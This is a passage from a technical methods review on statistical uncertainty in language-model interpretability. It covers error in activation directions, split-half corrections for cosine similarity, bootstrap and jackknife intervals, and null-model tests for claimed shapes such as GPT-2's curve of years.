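To know how precisely Modell has located the curve, we need the error in the directions uₖ, which even a narrow interval for R² wouldn't show. Each direction is an average over the n training works, so if we treat the functions as known, its error has a length of about √(T/n), where T is the total variance of the activations. If a direction accounts for 1% of T, the error would tilt it by about 5° with 14,751 works and about 18° with 1,000. This calculation leaves out the error in the functions, so a bootstrap that refits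 the whole probe would be better.

### Where activations depart from the assumptions

The PCA theorem and the Manifold Probe make different demands on the data, as the next table shows.

| Feature of the data | PCA theorem | Manifold Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Other content of the input | Acts like independent noise in each coordinate | Can affect coordinates together, but must be unrelated to the concept |
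| Several concepts at once | One hidden value has to describe them all | Allowed if their contributions add |
| Inputs | Independent draws | Independent draws |
| Sample size | Far fewer inputs than coordinates | Far more inputs than coordinates |

**Noise.** The coordinates of an activation clearly depend on one another, but this matters less than it seems for a claim about one trained model, because the functions Xⱼ are then fixed, and fixed functions count as independent in the theorem. The noise is the main difficulty. A model usually gives the same activation each time it processes the same input, so the "noise" in a study of dates is the rest of the input's content, such as its topic, language and grammar. A change of language probably affects thousands of coordinates together.

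PCA removes noise only if the noise is spread thinly over many directions. The noise vectors of two inputs have a typical cosine of only 0.016 if the noise is independent across 4,096 coordinates, but 0.32 if it varies equally along just ten directions. In the second case, adding coordinates doesn't lower the cosine, and PCA will return the ten directions as components. Rotating the activations first doesn't help either, because it leaves every dot product unchanged.

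For a claim about all models trained in a certain way, the functions Xⱼ count as random, because another training run would give different ones. Whiteley and colleagues would like to allow some dependence between the functions, but don't know of a suitable inequality for the proof. They have a weaker result that covers one pair of items at a time and requires the dependence to fade between coordinates far apart in the list. That could suit temperatures on successive days better than a neural network layer, where the order of the coordinates is arbitrary.

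**Superposition.** A prompt about a French film from 1974 involves a language, a medium and a date. Under the latent metric model, the hidden value would have to include all three, and the PCA scores would recover their combined shape. The number of dimensions, r, would also be much larger, and the required ratio of coordinates to inputs grows in proportion to r. The Manifold Probe handles this better because it uses the labels to separate one concept from the rest, but it assumes that the concepts' contributions add together. If a model represents the dates of songs and films along different curves, the probe will return an average that may match neither.

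**Correlated content.** Suppose that the early works in a dataset are mostly songs and the late ones mostly books. The average activation for a given date is then

φ(z) + E[η(ξ) | z],

where the last term is the average contribution of everything else among works from that date. That contribution shifts from songs towards books over time. The probe will include this shift in its curve for dates, and R² on the test half may even improve, because the same correlation holds there. More data of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong curve. Researchers could check for this by fitting the probe to songs, films and books separately and comparing the curves.

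**Sample size.** Modell trained the time probe on 3.6 works per coordinate, which is too many for the PCA theorem and may not be enough for the probe. Modell acknowledges that the method needs a large sample relative to the number of coordinates, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the most advanced models. When fewer examples are available, Modell suggests first using PCA to reduce the number of coordinates. But PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so it may discard most of a concept that the model represents weakly.

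Activations and embeddings often crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated inputs have high cosine similarity. This alone doesn't violate the theory, because adding the same vector to every representation leaves the distances between them unchanged. But if every vector had length 1, adding the same orthogonal vector of length 3 to each and rescaling to length 1 would shrink every path by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The path-length theorem would still hold, but any noise that the rescaling didn't shrink would be larger relative to the curve.

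Noise that depends on the input is more of a problem. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan et al., 2026) tracked each token's embedding, the vector a model looks up before its first layer, over the later part of training. In two families of models that predict the next token, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less than those of rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and average distance from the token's mean position. The pattern was weak or absent in two EuroBERT models, which learn by filling in missing words. The latent metric model assumes the same noise level for every item, so for claims about how geometry varies during training, it would overstate the uncertainty for common tokens and understate it for rare ones.

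Bernas and colleagues also cite tests in which token embeddings often failed to fit a single smooth manifold. The latent metric model can accommodate this, because its hidden values may form separate groups or a branching tree. But researchers can't assume that there is a smooth curve or surface to measure distances along.

### Using the theory when its conditions fail

The strongest reason to use the theory anyway is that its conditions can help researchers design studies. The Manifold Probe requires the concept to be independent of everything else in the input. Researchers who write their own prompts can meet this condition by putting every date into every context. They can't do this for real songs and films, but they know to worry about correlations between the concept and the rest of the input.

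The theory also implies that some claims need less evidence than others. Any continuous distortion should preserve the order of the years along a curve but not their spacing, so a researcher with modest evidence could reasonably claim the order and leave the spacing open.

Whiteley and colleagues also offer a practical way to choose the number of dimensions. They split the items into halves, project one half onto its leading directions, and measure how far the projected points would have to move to match the other half. They choose the number of directions that minimises this distance. In four simulations, the method came close to the true number of dimensions whenever that number was finite, while looking for a sharp drop in the plot of eigenvalues tended to give too few dimensions. If the distance keeps falling as they add directions, they take this as a sign that PCA may be unsuitable.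 This check is useful for someone with many inputs and few coordinates.

A critic could reply that the theory makes results it doesn't cover seem more trustworthy. Someone who reads that PCA is "uniformly consistent" may trust a loop in a plot of activations, although the theorem doesn't apply to correlated noise or to 15,000 inputs with 4,096 coordinates. The model is also so general that data can rarely contradict it. If distances don't match, one can say the kernel had the wrong form, and if the shape is unexpected, one can say the hidden values had that shape. Wang asks whether aspects of the model can be tested, and how to estimate its kernel geometry from finite samples.

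Neither the PCA theorem nor the path-length theorem justifies an interval for a curve in a language model's activations. But the advice on experimental design doesn't depend on the theorems holding exactly. Even when the noise is correlated, it is sensible to separate a concept from its context and to choose the number of dimensions by splitting the data.

Researchers can check an interval without relying on the theory by running a coverage study on real activations. For example, they could fit the Manifold Probe to all 29,503 works and treat the resulting curve as the truth. They would then repeatedly draw 1,000 works at random, compute a 95% interval for some length or angle each time, and count how often it contains the value from the full dataset. If works by the same artist are similar, they should sample artists instead and include all of each artist's works. If the intervals contain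 the full-dataset value only 70% of the time, they are too narrow or in the wrong place. A good result would apply only to this model, these kinds of works and samples of about this size, and it wouldn't reveal a bias that the full dataset shares, such as a correlation between date and medium.

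## Putting intervals on directions, angles and distances

A single direction is much easier to study than a curve. Researchers usually estimate it as the difference between two average activations, so we can work out its error by hand. But a direction has thousands of coordinates, and even if each one is fairly accurate, their small errors can add up to an error vector as long as the direction itself.

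### The noise in a difference of means

Suppose a researcher has n examples with the concept and n without it. If the true difference between the class averages is v, the researcher's estimate is v̂ = v + e, where e is the error.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within a class. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Averaging n independent examples divides each variance by n, so the error in one class average has an expected squared length of tr(Σ)/n. The two averages have independent errors, so these squared lengths add up:

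E‖e‖² = 2 tr(Σ)/n.

If the classes differ in size or spread, the formula becomes tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋.

Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within a class, and the true difference between the class means, v, has length 8. With 200 examples per class, the noise in the estimated difference has an expected squared length of 2 × 4,096/200, or about 41. In so many dimensions, the noise is almost perpendicular to v, so by Pythagoras the estimate has a squared length of about 64 + 41 = 105 and a length of about 10.2. Its cosine with the true direction is about 8/10.2, or 0.78, which is an angle of about 39°.

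Now a second researcher estimates the same direction from 400 new examples. The two errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to v, so the inner product of the two estimates is about 64. But each estimate has a squared length of 105, so their cosine is 64/105, or 0.61. Someone might conclude from this number that the researchers had found two related but distinct concepts.

The next table shows how the example changes with sample size. The last column gives the accuracy, on new data, of a classifier that projects each activation onto the estimated direction.

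| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two independent estimates | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 95% |
| 200 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.89 | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | over 99.9% |

With 25 examples per class, the classifier is right 95% of the time even though its direction is 66° from the true one. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a researcher has located a direction precisely.

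*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to another average, the average activation of a text's tokens, which researchers often use to represent the text. Averages over few tokens are noisier, so two short texts have a lower cosine similarity than two long ones even if their true averages are the same.

### When two directions share data

Independent noise makes directions look less similar, but shared noise makes them look more similar. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular true directions of length 8, and the researcher computes both by subtracting the average of the same 200 neutral examples. Both estimates then contain the error in that average, which has a squared length of about 20. Each estimate has a squared length of about 105, so their expected cosine is about 20/105, or 0.19, which is 12 times the typical size for random directions.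 Using separate neutral examples for each concept would remove this bias, but not any similarity between the true directions that comes from measuring both against the same underlying neutral average.

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) estimated directions for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Each direction was the average activation for an emotion minus the average for neutral speech, using 800 recordings per emotion from the same ten speakers. Kuli then compared directions built from five of the speakers with directions built from the other five. The cosines between different emotions fell, and Kuli attributes roughly a third of the original similarity to shared speaker identity. This may be an overestimate, because the split also removes the shared neutral recordings and halves the number of speakers per estimate, which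 lowers the cosine between any two directions.

Shared data also complicates comparisons between two versions of a model. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, discusses an earlier study that reported a cosine of 0.996 between a model's refusal directions before and after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. The study didn't report the number of prompts, and Varshney argues that readers can't interpret the cosine without it. If both directions come from the same prompts, they share most of their sampling error, which pushes the cosine towards 1 even if neither estimate is close to the true direction.

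### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

A researcher who wants an interval for the cosine of 0.61 might try the bootstrap. She redraws 200 examples per class with replacement from each of the two samples, recomputes both directions, and takes the cosine between them. She repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the cosines.

Each bootstrap redraw adds noise to an already noisy estimate. The squared length of each bootstrap direction is about 64 + 41 + 41 = 146, while the inner product between the two samples' directions stays near 64. The cosines therefore centre on 64/146, or 0.44, and 95% of them lie between about 0.42 and 0.46. This interval contains neither the observed cosine of 0.61 nor the true value of 1. More bootstrap repeats would estimate the centre more precisely but would not correct its bias.

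A common remedy is to reflect the interval around the original estimate, which gives about 0.76 to 0.80 and still excludes 1. Centring the interval on 0.61 instead gives roughly 0.59 to 0.63. That is a reasonable interval for how well two estimates from 200 examples per class agree, but it gives no information about the angle between the true directions.

With only one sample, the bootstrap errs the other way. Two bootstrap directions from the same sample share its original error, so their cosine is about 105/146, or 0.72, whereas directions from two independent samples would have a cosine of 0.61. Calling a direction "stable under resampling" on this basis overstates how well it would replicate.

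Regression coefficients, which are closer to the weights of a probe, have a related problem. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) simulated regressions in which the number of coordinates was a sizeable fraction of the number of examples, and found that the usual method of resampling whole examples gave intervals that were too wide. Some least-squares intervals were already 15% too wide with one coordinate for every ten examples, and a probe often has more coordinates than examples.

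### The split-half correction

To correct the cosine for noise, the researcher needs the squared lengths of the true directions, which she can estimate by splitting each sample.

1. Divide the examples behind direction A into two halves, with both classes in each half, and estimate the direction from each half. Call the results v̂A₁ and v̂A₂. Do the same for direction B.
2. Take the inner product v̂A₁ · v̂A₂. The two halves have independent errors, so on average this equals the squared length of the true direction.
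3. Repeat over many random splits and average the inner products.
4. Use these averages in place of the squared lengths in the cosine:

corrected cosine = (v̂A · v̂B) / √[(v̂A₁ · v̂A₂)(v̂B₁ · v̂B₂)].

In the worked example, the noise in each half's estimate has squared length 82, but the inner product of the two halves' estimates still averages 64. The corrected cosine is 64/√(64 × 64) = 1. The numerator uses the full samples, which must not share any examples.

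The psychologist Charles Spearman published this kind of correction in 1904. *When does training on downscaled images yield the same gradients?* (2026) applies a version of it to training gradients. It divides the cosine between two conditions by the geometric mean of each condition's cosine with an independent repeat of itself. Some conditions are noisier than others, and without the correction they would look further from the original.

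With large numbers of examples, the researcher can skip the splitting and subtract an estimate of 2 tr(Σ)/n from the squared length of v̂. Varshney appears to do the equivalent for refusal directions, where the length fell only from 61.43 to 61.33, in units of the standard deviation of one coordinate.

The corrected cosine also needs an interval. The jackknife leaves out one sampling unit at a time and recomputes the result. If T₍₋ⱼ₎ is the result without unit j, and T̄ is the average of these m results, the squared standard error is

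((m − 1)/m) × Σⱼ (T₍₋ⱼ₎ − T̄)².

When the two directions come from separate samples, the researcher applies this formula to each sample and adds the squared standard errors. In the example, the true standard error of the corrected cosine is about 0.014. The jackknife would give about 0.020, because it double-counts the part of the error that comes from products of noise. The interval is then about 0.96 to 1.04, which is correctly centered but a little wide.

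A corrected cosine can exceed 1, and will do so about half the time if the two true directions are identical. Researchers should not clip such values before computing the interval, because clipping would pull the average below 1.

Anyone using the bootstrap should split the data first and then resample within each half. Otherwise, copies of the same data point end up in both halves, and its error counts as signal. Even with the split done first, the bootstrap standard error is about 1.7 times too large in the example.

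An interval for the cosine between two directions that contains 1 doesn't prove that the directions are the same. Varshney suggests writing "no detected movement" rather than "preservation" unless the researcher has run an equivalence test. For example, she could decide in advance that directions with a cosine above 0.95 count as the same for her purposes, and claim agreement only if the whole interval lies above 0.95.

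### When the correction is unstable

The correction divides by an estimated squared length, so it is unreliable when that length is close to zero. If the true difference in the example had length 1 rather than 8, its squared length would be 1, and the estimate would have a standard error of 0.93. About one estimate in seven would be negative, which leaves the corrected cosine undefined. Small positive estimates can produce cosines far outside the range from -1 to 1. In such cases, the researcher should report that the sample is too small to locate the direction.

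How strong the signal must be depends on how the noise spreads. When the signal is weak, the standard error of the squared length is about

(2 tr(Σ)/n) × √(2/D),

where D is the effective dimension of the noise. With equal noise in all 4,096 coordinates, this is 0.9. If a few directions carry most of the variance and D is 100, it is 5.8, and a difference of length 2 would be hard to tell from zero. As a rough rule, the estimated squared length should be at least four times its standard error before anyone divides by it.

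A study of sentiment in three languages shows the value and limits of the correction. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) estimated directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on the same topic. They compared directions from texts by native speakers with directions from translated texts, and calculated the cosine to expect if the true directions were identical and the estimates differed only because of noise.

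In one Gemma model, the cosine between the native and human-translated Yoruba directions was 0.06. Noise alone would have reduced the cosine of identical directions to about 0.08, so this near-zero value doesn't show whether the directions differ. The interval for this comparison was undefined. In another model, AfroLlama, the cosine between the native and machine-translated Yoruba directions was 0.16, whereas identical directions would have given 0.57 because of noise. The 95% interval for the gap between those two values was 0.22 to 0.61, so the directions probably do differ, even though their cosine is larger than the one in Gemma.

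Translating native texts into English and back gave the opposite problem. All 15 cosines with the original texts were higher than they should have been given the noise, which is equivalent to corrected cosines above 1. Said and colleagues point out that the back-translations come from the native texts, so the two samples share errors.

Many papers report cosines without the information needed to correct them for noise. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an absolute cosine of 0.08 between directions for correct answers on two question datasets, TruthfulQA and HaluEval. This could mean that the directions differ or that the estimates are noisy. However, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, where 0.5 is guessing. A noisy estimate of the right direction would usually score above 0.5, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

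### Splitting and resampling whole templates

Prompts from the same template share errors, so the noise depends on the effective sample size rather than the number of prompts. Suppose the 200 examples per class come from 20 templates with ten prompts each, and prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3 in every coordinate. The squared length of the noise then rises from 41 to 152, and two estimates of the same direction from different sets of templates have a cosine of about 0.30.

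If the researcher splits the prompts at random, nearly every template ends up in both halves. The halves then agree partly because they share templates, and their inner product averages about 175 when it should be 64. The corrected cosine between two independent sets of templates would be 0.37 instead of 1. To avoid this, she needs to put all prompts from a template in the same half and leave out whole templates in the jackknife.

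The right sampling unit depends on the data. Said and colleagues had four pairs of messages for each topic and kept all four together. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, wrote 45 prompts about each of 768 patients and ran them on four language models, which gave 138,240 classifications. When they tested their probes, they kept all of a patient's prompts in the same fold. Keeping them together would also suit a split-half correction, because the patient is the sampling unit.

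Said and colleagues tested their jackknife intervals on simulated data with weak signals, correlated noise and unequal variances, in up to 1,536 dimensions. Their 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.3% and 99.7% of the time. The tests included plain cosines and split-half agreement but not the corrected cosine, so a researcher who relies on the correction should run a similar simulation with the number of templates she uses.

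### How much directions vary in practice

In recent measurements, agreement between two estimates of the same direction from separate parts of the data ranges from almost perfect to almost none. The next table gives the cosine between the two estimates in each case.

| Direction | Data behind each estimate | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, one Qwen model (Varshney) | 128 prompts per class | 0.98 to 0.99 |
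| English sentiment, four models (Said and colleagues) | 7 or 8 topics | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| Hausa sentiment, same models | 7 or 8 topics | 0.59 to 0.76 |
| Yoruba sentiment, same models | 7 or 8 topics | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Anger in speech, Moshi (Kuli) | 5 speakers | 0.65 |
| Happiness in speech, Moshi | 5 speakers | 0.60 |

The refusal direction is so reproducible because its classes are far apart. Varshney measured a separation of 33 to 61 standard deviations of one coordinate, compared with 8 in the worked example. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so part of the separation may reflect style rather than harm. Sampling error in a direction like this is small even with a hundred prompts. Estimating directions for subtle concepts, or in languages that a model handles badly, takes far more data.

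This precision is enough to detect small changes. Varshney compared the refusal direction in the original model with the direction in a simulated 4-bit copy, using the same 89 prompts per class, and got a cosine of 0.965. Within the 4-bit copy, directions estimated from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits. The change between models is therefore larger than the estimate's noise, even though using the same prompts for both should have raised the cosine. For an 8-bit copy the cosine was 0.9999, and Varshney detected no change.

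Kuli's numbers are harder to interpret. The anger direction from one half of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half, and 0.60 with the direction for surprise. If surprise is about as reproducible as anger, the corrected cosine is about 0.92, so the two true directions are nearly the same. This fits Kuli's finding that adding either direction to Moshi's activations made it sound happy more often than angry or surprised. A probe still distinguished anger from surprise about 88% of the time at the same layer, so the model represents the difference. The 0.92 is very uncertain because it comes from only ten speakers.

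Accuracy and reproducibility can diverge widely, as they do for sentiment in Yoruba. In one Gemma model, the sentiment directions estimated from two halves of the topics had a cosine of 0.10, with an interval of −0.10 to 0.30. A probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of new messages correctly, with an interval of 54% to 72%.

Reproducible directions can also represent the wrong concept. Said and colleagues chose AfroLlama's layer for Yoruba only by how well directions agreed, and the agreement was 0.94 on the topics used to choose it. But that direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.

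Said and colleagues also trained probes on each half of the topics and compared the two sets of weights. The weights agreed less than the differences of means in all 23 comparisons, and the interval for the gap excluded zero in 17. For English in the same Gemma model, the agreement was 0.52 for probe weights and 0.86 for differences of means. The comparison somewhat favours differences of means, because the researchers chose the layers where those were most reproducible. But it makes sense that weights vary more, since many different weight vectors can classify a small dataset equally well.

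The split-half correction is less reliable for probes, because their error may not behave like independent noise added to a fixed vector. One option is to train every probe on a half-sample and divide the cosine between the A and B probes by the geometric mean of the two self-agreements. This at least avoids assuming how fast the error shrinks with more data.

A **concept activation vector** is a direction that separates examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, from random examples. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this for image, tabular, text and image-text models, with N between 10 and 300. Vectors computed as differences of means varied least for a given amount of computing time.

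Their theorem treats the concept examples as fixed, which matters because these are often scarce. One widely used image dataset has about 50 per concept. With the noise from the worked example, 50 concept examples and 200 random ones give a squared error of 102. Raising the random examples to 2,000 lowers it only to 84, because the concept examples alone contribute 82. For a claim about a concept in general, adding concept examples would therefore reduce the error much more than adding random ones.

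The score can vary even when the direction is stable. Researchers often report a score equal to the share of images in a class for which moving along the direction raises the model's output for that class. Wenkmann and Garreau found that this score often stopped getting more precise as N grew, because some images have a sensitivity to the concept so close to zero that its sign keeps changing. Averaging the score over several independent sets of random examples worked better. *α-TCAV* (2026) likewise notes that the direction's variance falls as 1/N but the score's variance may not.

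A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed steering vectors for 36 datasets in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using between 15 and 150 pairs of examples. It compared each vector with a reference vector computed from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity with the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. It rose faster for behaviours that were easier to steer.

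These cosines overstate how well the vectors would replicate, because each smaller set came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Even pure noise would give a cosine of about √(100/500), or 0.45, at 100 pairs. After correcting for this overlap, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to a cosine of about 0.76 between vectors from two separate sets of 100. The study used 250 pairs for its main experiments. By the same calculation, a dataset that just reached 0.95 at 150 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.91 between vectors from two separate sets of 250.

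### Subspaces, distances and projections

**Angles between subspaces.** If a concept spans several directions, researchers compare subspaces using principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.

Noise affects the weakest dimensions most. Suppose two researchers independently estimate the same three-dimensional subspace, whose directions have lengths 8, 8 and 1, with the same noise as before. The cosines of the principal angles between their estimates will be about 0.61, 0.61 and 0.02. The researchers might conclude that their subspaces share two dimensions and differ in the third, although the true subspaces are identical.

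The split-half correction extends to this case if the researcher replaces each squared length with a matrix of inner products between the directions from the two halves. But the method inverts this matrix, so one weak dimension can make every corrected angle unstable. It is safer to drop dimensions that don't reproduce across halves, and to report doing so.

**Distances between class centres.** The distance between two class averages overestimates the true distance for the same reason that the estimated direction is too long. In the example, the true squared distance is 64, but the estimates average 105 and their bootstrap values centre on 146. The inner product of the two half-sample differences estimates the squared distance without bias. With many splits, its standard error in the example is about 1.8, so the interval is roughly 60 to 68.

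The bias also makes distances look more equal. If one pair of centres is truly 4 apart and another 8 apart, the estimated distances average about 7.5 and 10.2, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4. Noisy estimates of the seven weekday centres will therefore tend to look more evenly spaced than the true centres are.

Neuroscientists have dealt with this problem for years because brain recordings are noisy. *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory* estimates distances between patterns of neural activity by multiplying two independent estimates of the same difference. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) develops methods for testing models of such distances while accounting for variation in both the subjects and the experimental conditions. Some geometric measures have no unbiased estimator. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves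 this for the squared Procrustes distance and for centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common score for comparing models.

**Projections on a fixed direction.** The plain bootstrap works well for projections of new activations onto a direction fixed in advance. Each prompt contributes one number, so the other 4,095 dimensions don't affect the interval.

In the worked example, projecting 200 new examples per class onto the estimated direction would give a gap of about 6.2 between the class averages, with a standard error of 0.1. The ordinary bootstrap would give a good interval of about 6.0 to 6.4. This interval is for the gap along the estimated direction, which is smaller than the gap of 8 along the true direction. Reusing the original examples would inflate the gap to 10.2.

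The last table lists a suitable interval for each quantity. "Template" stands for whatever sampling unit the claim requires.

| Quantity | Main bias | Suitable interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two estimated directions | Towards 0 from independent noise; upwards if they share examples | Split-half correction with a jackknife over templates |
| Cosine between an estimated and a fixed direction | Towards 0, but less strongly | The same, correcting only the estimated direction's length |
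| Angles between subspaces | Weak dimensions look unrelated | Matrix version of the correction, for dimensions that reproduce |
| Distance between class centres | Too long, and too similar across pairs | Inner product of halves with a jackknife over templates |
| Average projection on a fixed direction | None with new data | Ordinary bootstrap over templates |

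## Testing whether a shape is more than chance

Many arrangements of points look like a curve, a loop or separate clusters in a plot, and some methods return a shape for any data. A researcher therefore needs to know how often her analysis would find an equally impressive shape if the claimed structure were absent. This requires a null model, which describes how the data would look without that structure.

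### Computing a p-value by simulation

The test uses a score that is high when the claimed shape is present, such as the correlation between calendar order and position along a curve. The researcher generates K datasets from the null model, repeats the whole analysis on each, and computes

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the real one)/(K + 1).

If 3 of 99 null scores are at least as large as the real score, p is 4/100, or 0.04. The formula adds 1 because, if the null model is right, the real dataset is one more draw from it, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, the test is valid for any K. K only limits the smallest possible p-value, which is about 0.048 with 20 null datasets and 0.0099 with 100.

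Repeating the whole analysis includes repeating every choice that depended on the data. If a researcher looked at four planes and kept the one with the roundest picture, or searched over layers, she has to do the same in each null dataset.

### What each null model rules out

A null model keeps some features of the data and randomises the rest. If the real data score higher than the null data, the features the null model keeps are not enough to explain the result.

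| Null model | What it keeps | What a rejection rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Every activation | The labels have nothing to do with where the points lie |
| Gaussian data with the same covariance | The spread of the data in every direction | The points form a single stretched cloud without gaps, holes or bends |
| Smooth random sequences | How similar the activations of neighbouring values are | The values are in order, but there is no further structure |
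| Same architecture with random weights | The texts and the network's design | The structure is there without training |

Shuffling labels can't test a claim about shape alone, because it doesn't move any points. If the claim is that activations form a ring, whatever their labels, the ring will be just as round after shuffling. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists rotating all the activations at random, but this preserves every distance, so it can't test a shape either. Random rotation would suit a claim about individual neurons.

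Gaussian data is a good null model for claims about clusters, because clustering methods return clusters even when the data has none. If points follow a bell curve along one direction, the best way to split them into two groups along it is at the mean. This split accounts for 64% of the variance along that direction, and the group averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart. A single Gaussian cloud can therefore produce numbers that might look like evidence of two kinds of input. Rejecting this null doesn't prove that clusters exist, since a few extreme activations can also make the data non-Gaussian.

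A Gaussian comparison would also help with the search for circles in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues ranked groups of SAE directions partly by the mutual information between the two coordinates of a plane, minimized over rotations. For Gaussian data the true value is zero, because some rotation always makes the coordinates independent. But they estimated it by sorting points into a 40-by-40 grid, which gives a positive value for any finite sample and usually a larger one for smaller samples. Groups that are rarely active have fewer points, so they could rank too high. Subtracting the average estimate for Gaussian data with the same covariance and number of points would largely correct this.

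### Sentiment in an untrained network

A network with random weights can appear to represent a concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the token activations in each sentence. They then computed principal components at every layer and correlated each one with whether the review was positive. The correlation had a p-value below 0.05 for several combinations of layer and component. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance.

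The researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of correlations they computed. With 300 sentences, any correlation above about 0.11 in absolute value has a p-value below 0.05. If there were 13 layers and 20 components per layer, for example, about 13 of the 260 correlations would pass that threshold by chance. A Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about 0.21. The researchers don't expect their correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

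The probe's accuracy probably reflects a real relationship, because even a random network gives "wonderful" and "awful" different vectors, and these affect the sentence's average. Correcting for multiple comparisons therefore doesn't explain the accuracy away. For the same reason, some correlations would probably survive correction, given enough sentences. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

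The paper's appendix therefore compares trained networks with random ones. For sentiment, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 sentences, using ordinary BERT and 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies at a 5% threshold. For each layer, at least five of the 100 random copies did as well as the trained model.

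This result shows that accuracy well above guessing is poor evidence of learned structure. Training may still have taught BERT something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks tended to grow in later layers. The probes also fit 768 weights from about 900 sentences at a time, so overfitting may have hidden a real difference.

The same test gave a more positive result for parts of speech. With 500 sentences, probes on BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the words alone.

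For a third task, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the end of the network the gap was about 25 standard deviations of the random results, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

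Randomising the whole network tests whether training created the structure, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers add to what the embeddings already contain. A claim that a model builds a map of the world as it processes text needs the second test, because the embeddings alone give an R² of 0.45.

### The years of the twentieth century

A test can decisively reject one null model while leaving other claims open, as the curve of years in GPT-2 small shows. Modell and colleagues measured each activation's distance along the curve from the average for 1900 and found a Kendall correlation of 0.97 between this distance and the year.

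Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With one point per year there are 4,950 pairs, so a correlation of 0.97 means that about 74 of them are in the wrong order. If the order were random, the correlation would average zero, with a standard deviation of

√[2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))],

which is 0.068 for n = 100. The observed value is more than 14 standard deviations above zero.

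The model's activations may include many tokens for each year, and these aren't independent, so a permutation test should keep each year's tokens together when it shuffles. Setting n = 100 treats each year as one observation, and even then the order is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The result also rules out a closed ring. On a ring, the distance from 1900 would rise until about 1950 and then fall, so its correlation with the year would be close to zero. Engels and colleagues described the years as circular, using the principal components that showed this most clearly, whereas Modell and colleagues described an open curve.

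**One-dimensionality.** Rejecting random order doesn't show that the years lie on a thin curve. Suppose the points were scattered evenly over a flat strip 100 units long and 30 wide, with the year given by position along the length. The Kendall correlation between year and straight-line distance from the middle of the 1900 end would be about 0.98, slightly higher than in GPT-2. To test whether the representation is one-dimensional, a researcher could fit a curve to activations from half of the contexts and measure how far activations from the other half lie from it. If that distance is much larger than the gap between neighbouring years, "curve" describes the activations poorly, though their averages may still lie on one.

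Engels and colleagues found the group of SAE directions for years by inspecting about 500 of their 1,000 groups. A search of that size can't produce a result 14 standard deviations from zero by luck, so the order of the years remains significant after any reasonable correction for the search. But they reconstructed the activations from this group alone, with all other directions set to zero. If GPT-2 also represents years along directions in other groups, the full shape could be different. Shuffling the years can't reveal this, because every shuffled dataset uses the same group. It also can't show whether another SAE would find the same group.

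**Other models.** The test used one network, so a tiny p-value doesn't make the result more likely to hold in another. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 groups in the larger model Mistral 7B and reported no curve representing years. This is weak evidence that Mistral lacks one, since they used a different grouping method and didn't inspect every group. Research on why such shapes arise provides better evidence that the curve is common.

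### Arches and loops from ordered data

Principal components often turn a straight line into an arch. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied this using 669 votes in the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured how often each pair of 401 regularly voting members disagreed, then applied multidimensional scaling, a method closely related to PCA that places items on a map according to the distances between them. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

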